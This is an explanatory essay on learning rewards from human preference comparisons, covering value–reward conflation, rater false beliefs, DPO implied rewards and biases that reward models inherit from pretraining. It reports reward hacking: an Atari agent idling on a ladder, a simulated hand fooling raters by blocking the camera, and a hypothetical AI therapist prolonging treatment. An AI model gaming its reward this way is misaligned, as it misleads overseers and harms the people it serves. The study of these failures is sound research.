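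A network never learns the advantage exactly, and small errors can accumulate. An agent that wrongly receives +0.1 for each step around a four-step loop gains 0.4 per lap and may never finish the task. If every loop loses points, the agent may hurry to finish even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as a reward with choosing the action that has the highest advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method did better from whether the best loop gained or lost points and whether the agent should finish the task.

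Their analysis also suggests another way to understand how language models are trained. In the methods they discuss, engineers treat each reply as if nothing followed it, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. That would be short-sighted if the scores were rewards in a long conversation. But if the scores are advantages, they already include the rater's view of what each reply leads to, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

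Suppose raters prefer an assistant that asks about a traveller's budget to one that immediately names a hotel, because the question leads to a better suggestion. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring reply will ask about the budget. If engineers instead trained it to maximise its total score over a conversation, it might keep asking questions and never name a hotel. This would not happen if the network had learned the advantage accurately, because a question has no advantage once its answer is known.

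### How a small mixture can reverse the result

Marklund and colleagues study what happens when the fitted reward contains value instead of advantage. The difference matters most when an agent can stay where it is. With advantage as the reward, staying in a promising situation earns r + V\*(s) − V\*(s), which is r. With value as the reward, the agent earns V\*(s) for every step it stays.

They show the consequences in an environment with three situations. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at the instrumental goal. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which leads straight back to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always move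 on. This gives an average of

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

which is about 0.97 if M is 100 and ε is 0.01.

Suppose the fitted reward is right everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is 5 instead of −1. An agent that stays there collects 5 per step. An agent that keeps moving averages about 1.03 per step (0.01 × 105 / 1.02), because it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. Training therefore produces an agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever, with a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible. In this example, any fitted reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal has the same effect.

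Marklund and colleagues say that a fitted reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − w)r + wV\*

where w is the degree of conflation, greater than 0 and at most 1. Here V\* measures future reward relative to the long-run average. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, it is about 97 higher at the instrumental goal than in the common state. A mixture with only 3% value therefore puts the instrumental goal at 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9, which is enough to keep the agent there. They prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the worst outcome follows if M is large enough and ε small enough.

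They also prove that the usual fitting method can completely conflate reward with value. Suppose raters take expected future reward into account, each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the situations together. With unlimited data, the method, which assumes that raters judge by partial return, then recovers their value function plus a constant. If that value function is accurate and ε = 0.01, the agent stays at the instrumental goal whenever M exceeds about 1.01. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the same failure.

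Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned Atari games from reward functions fitted partly to human preferences. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The fitted reward function rewarded it for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. The agent needed the key to complete the level, but completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

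Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving learned avoidance. An AI therapist treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for gradually longer periods. Its reward is learned from choices between transcripts of human therapists' sessions, and these choices favour sessions in which the patient manages to wait for a minute. Because a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, the AI therapist could get the most reward by asking for one-minute waits forever.

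In both cases, the agent can't often return to the situation people really want, but it can easily stay in or return to one that merely leads there. Marklund and colleagues consider these two features dangerous. Their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-situation environment. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real networks, whose errors are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The examples make the problem plausible in larger systems but don't show how common it is.

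### What the rater believes will happen next

One remedy is to fit reward and expected future reward as separate quantities. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give a clip the score

S = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + V(s_T)

where V(s_T) is what the rater expects after the clip ends. They call this the bootstrapped return. The rater's expectations need not be correct.

In their example, a rater wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. The rater thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, and therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. The left edge is actually a dead end. An engineer who uses the regret model and assumes the rater knows the grid must conclude that something on the left is rewarding. The bootstrapped model instead represents the rater's mistake as a high V for the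 left edge, and its reward function still assigns reward only to the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions: a reward function can express the rater's long-run preferences, and the rater compares clips by consistently imagining how each would continue. In their simulations, the method recovered the reward function even when choices reflected false beliefs about the environment.

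Separating r from V depends on having suitable comparisons. The comparison between the key and the coin shows only that r + V is 4 higher for the key. But two clips could both end with the agent holding a key in the same place, with the agent picking up a coin on the way in only one of them. If the coin does not affect what follows, V is the same for both clips and the choice between them shows the reward for the coin. Comparisons between complete answers to one prompt may offer few such matches, because different answers usually have different consequences.

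### What the rater believes has already happened

A rater can also misjudge what a clip shows. In an early experiment, engineers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Raters sometimes approved videos in which the hand only appeared to grasp the ball because it was between the ball and the camera, so the robot learned to put its hand there.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest crediting the approval to what the rater believed. They describe behaviour by features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw. If R(f) is how much the rater likes feature f, then

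rating = Σ (believed amount of f) × R(f)

true worth = Σ (actual amount of f) × R(f)

where both sums run over all the features. An engineer who knows what the rater believed can use the ratings to work out R, then apply R to what actually happened.

In an invented example, a rater gives +1 to a program that works but has a security flaw she misses. Since she believed only that it worked, R(works) = 1, and her rating is consistent with any value of R(flaw), including a positive one. A system trained on such ratings might therefore learn to write insecure code. If she notices the flaw in a second working program and rates it −2, then R(flaw) = −3. The engineer can then work out that the first program was worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her, although she rated it +1.

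Lang and Forré prove that, if the engineer has no other information about R, this method leaves no ambiguity when adding and subtracting multiples of the believed features in the rated examples can produce the actual features of anything the system might do. In the example, two programs are enough because the rater noticed the flaw in one of them. More ratings of programs with flaws she missed would not help.

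In practice, nobody has a complete list of a rater's concepts or knows her beliefs about every example. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of her beliefs can replace the exact one if the broader model is unambiguous and can represent every combination of ratings and true worth that the exact one allows. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, but describe this as preliminary. Their main analysis also assumes that the rater can give numerical ratings, which are easier to work with than a record of choices.

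### Aversions in the labels

A rater's learned aversions affect her choices in the same way as her hopes about keys and chests. Suppose Ines and Marta compare two suggestions for a Saturday. One involves meeting a dog, and the other is a museum visit, which they both value at 1. Ines's critic gives meeting a dog 1.75 and Marta's gives it −5. If they choose by the Boltzmann rule, Ines prefers the dog 68% of the time and Marta 0.2%.

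If half the raters are like Ines and half are like Marta, the dog wins 34% of comparisons. A trained reward model then scores the dog about 0.66 below the museum, since ln(0.34/0.66) ≈ −0.66. That score describes a person who mildly prefers museums to dogs, which neither woman does. It also doesn't show that Marta's fear came from one bite, or that meeting a dog has an average reward of 1.88. If she had known that average, she would have preferred the dog 71% of the time.

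Whether Marta's choice is a mistake depends on what the engineers want to learn, though her label is the same either way. An assistant that plans her Saturdays should probably respect her fear of dogs, but one that gives everyone advice about dogs should not treat her fear as evidence that they are bad company.

A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong thing when a rater's aversion rests on a false belief. Suppose a rater watches the animal from the light-and-shock example and doesn't know that the experimenter has disconnected the shock. She prefers a clip in which it jumps to one in which it stays. If engineers treat her choice as evidence of reward, the fitted reward favours jumping whether or not a shock would follow. An agent trained on it might jump at the light even in a box with no electric floor. The bootstrapped model could instead represent her fear as a low V for staying,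 and her reward for jumping could be 0.

Raters' labels can reflect values that an innate reward function leaves out. Raters who have never taken heroin will usually reject an answer that recommends it, so a trained reward model can learn to give that answer a low score. The score would reflect warnings and beliefs about addiction that no recording of the raters' reward signals could supply. But one could not tell from the score whether the raters objected to the harm, the illegality or the assistant's manners.

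### The reward implied by a policy

Engineers don't have to keep the trained reward model as a separate network. When they train a policy π on its scores, they usually also penalize π for moving away from the policy it started as, called the reference policy π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy should maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does this best is

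π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which compares two answers to the same prompt. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this identity to fit a policy directly to people's choices, a method they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts π until the rewards π implies make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

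Suppose β is 1, and training raises the probability of answer A from 5% to 15% and lowers that of answer B from 80% to 60%. Training has multiplied A's probability by 3 and B's by 0.75. The implied reward for A is ln(3/0.75), or about 1.39, higher than for B, which corresponds to raters preferring A 80% of the time. But the trained policy gives B four times as often as A. An observer who saw only its answers would conclude that B was better, and would need the reference policy to find out that the raters preferred A.

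DPO stores the training signal in the difference between two policies, whereas the older method stores it in a separate network. Fitted to the rater's choice, either method would imply a reward 4 higher for the key than for the coin. Neither shows where her values are, because her choice did not record whether she preferred the key due to a learned estimate, a belief about chests or a habit from other games.

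The success of these methods also does not show what raters base their choices on. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes contrastive preference learning, a related method that also fits a policy directly but assumes that choices are based on regret. It also cites a 2024 result that the main way of fine-tuning language models with human feedback can be derived from either partial return or regret. A well-behaved language model is therefore compatible with either account of how its raters chose.

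### Whether the implied reward is a good judge

The identity holds exactly only for a fully optimized policy, and it guarantees nothing about answers unlike those the raters compared. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) addresses why a language model used in this way tends to judge answers poorly in practice.

The way each kind of model computes a score suggests one likely reason. An explicit trained reward model typically reads a whole answer and converts the network's internal summary of it into a number. The implied reward is instead a sum over the individual words:

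r(x, y) = β Σ ln(π(word | text so far) / π_ref(word | text so far)) + a term for the prompt

The implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of the words in an answer, so it depends directly on wording. Suppose training doubles the probability that an answer begins with "Yes" but doesn't change the probability that it begins with "Certainly". If β, the scaling factor, is 1 and the rest of the answer contributes equally, the "Yes" version gets 0.69 more reward, even though both versions mean the same thing. An explicit reward model can also score the two versions differently, but it can avoid this if its internal summary treats the two words alike.

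Other researchers look for a reward in language models that have had no training on comparisons. A language model learns to predict the next word of human text, and one can treat this as a form of IRL in which the writers are the agents. In a version that *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) examines, engineers first train a specialist model π_s on good examples of a type of writing, then use its confidence as the reward for each word:

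r = ln π_s(word | text so far)

This is the reward an IRL observer gets by setting V to 0 everywhere. Maximizing it causes what the paper calls triviality bias. If three possible next words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a policy that uses them in those proportions gets an average reward of about −0.90, while one that always picks the most likely word gets −0.51. Training on this reward therefore pushes the policy towards the most predictable text, even though the good writers it learned from often chose something else. The proposed correction compares the specialist with a general model and adjusts for how probable each word is. This partly resembles DPO, where a high probability is rewarded only if it exceeds the reference policy's.

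*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trained classifiers on the internal representations of general language models such as Llama and Mistral, rather than on their word probabilities. The classifiers performed well and transferred across subjects. The researchers take this as evidence that the representations encode reward signals and could support a general-purpose reward model.

This result supports a claim about information more readily than one about values. A network trained on millions of arguments and reviews may represent which answers people would approve of without tending to give those answers. The classifier also needs examples of good and bad outputs, and whoever labels them determines what the signal measures.

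### What trained reward models inherit

Most trained reward models start as language models, so they have already learned a great deal before they are trained on human judgements. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) investigates how much of this survives that training. The researchers took trained reward models and had them score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary as a response to a prompt. They then used word lists from psychology to measure which kinds of value were associated with the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

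The results differed depending on whether the trained reward models were built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers traced the differences to the word probabilities of the instruction-tuned models, and then to those of the original pretrained models, partly by using the same kind of identity as DPO. If one model gives a word a probability of 2% and another gives it 1%, the difference in log-probability is ln 2, or 0.69, which can be treated as an implied reward for the word. These implied rewards showed the same pattern of bias as the trained reward models.

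Companies also train on different comparisons, which could explain some of the differences. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The biases reappeared and persisted. Because these models learned from the same choices, the raters can't have caused the differences between them.

This can happen partly because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the comparisons constrain only the differences in score between answers that raters saw. If raters compared thousands of recipes and summaries but never two answers about ambition, many sets of scores for answers about ambition would fit their choices equally well. The network's scores for those answers would depend largely on how it already represented ambition. More comparisons about ambition should reduce the bias, but no dataset can cover everything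 that people might ask about.

Reading a reward model as a record of its raters' values may attribute preferences to them that came from the pretraining text. Training reward models on the same choices from several base models can reveal some of these errors, because a preference that appears with Llama but not with Gemma probably did not come from the raters. Agreement between the reward models is weaker evidence that a preference did come from the raters, since companies train their base models on much of the same text and the models could share a bias that no rater holds.
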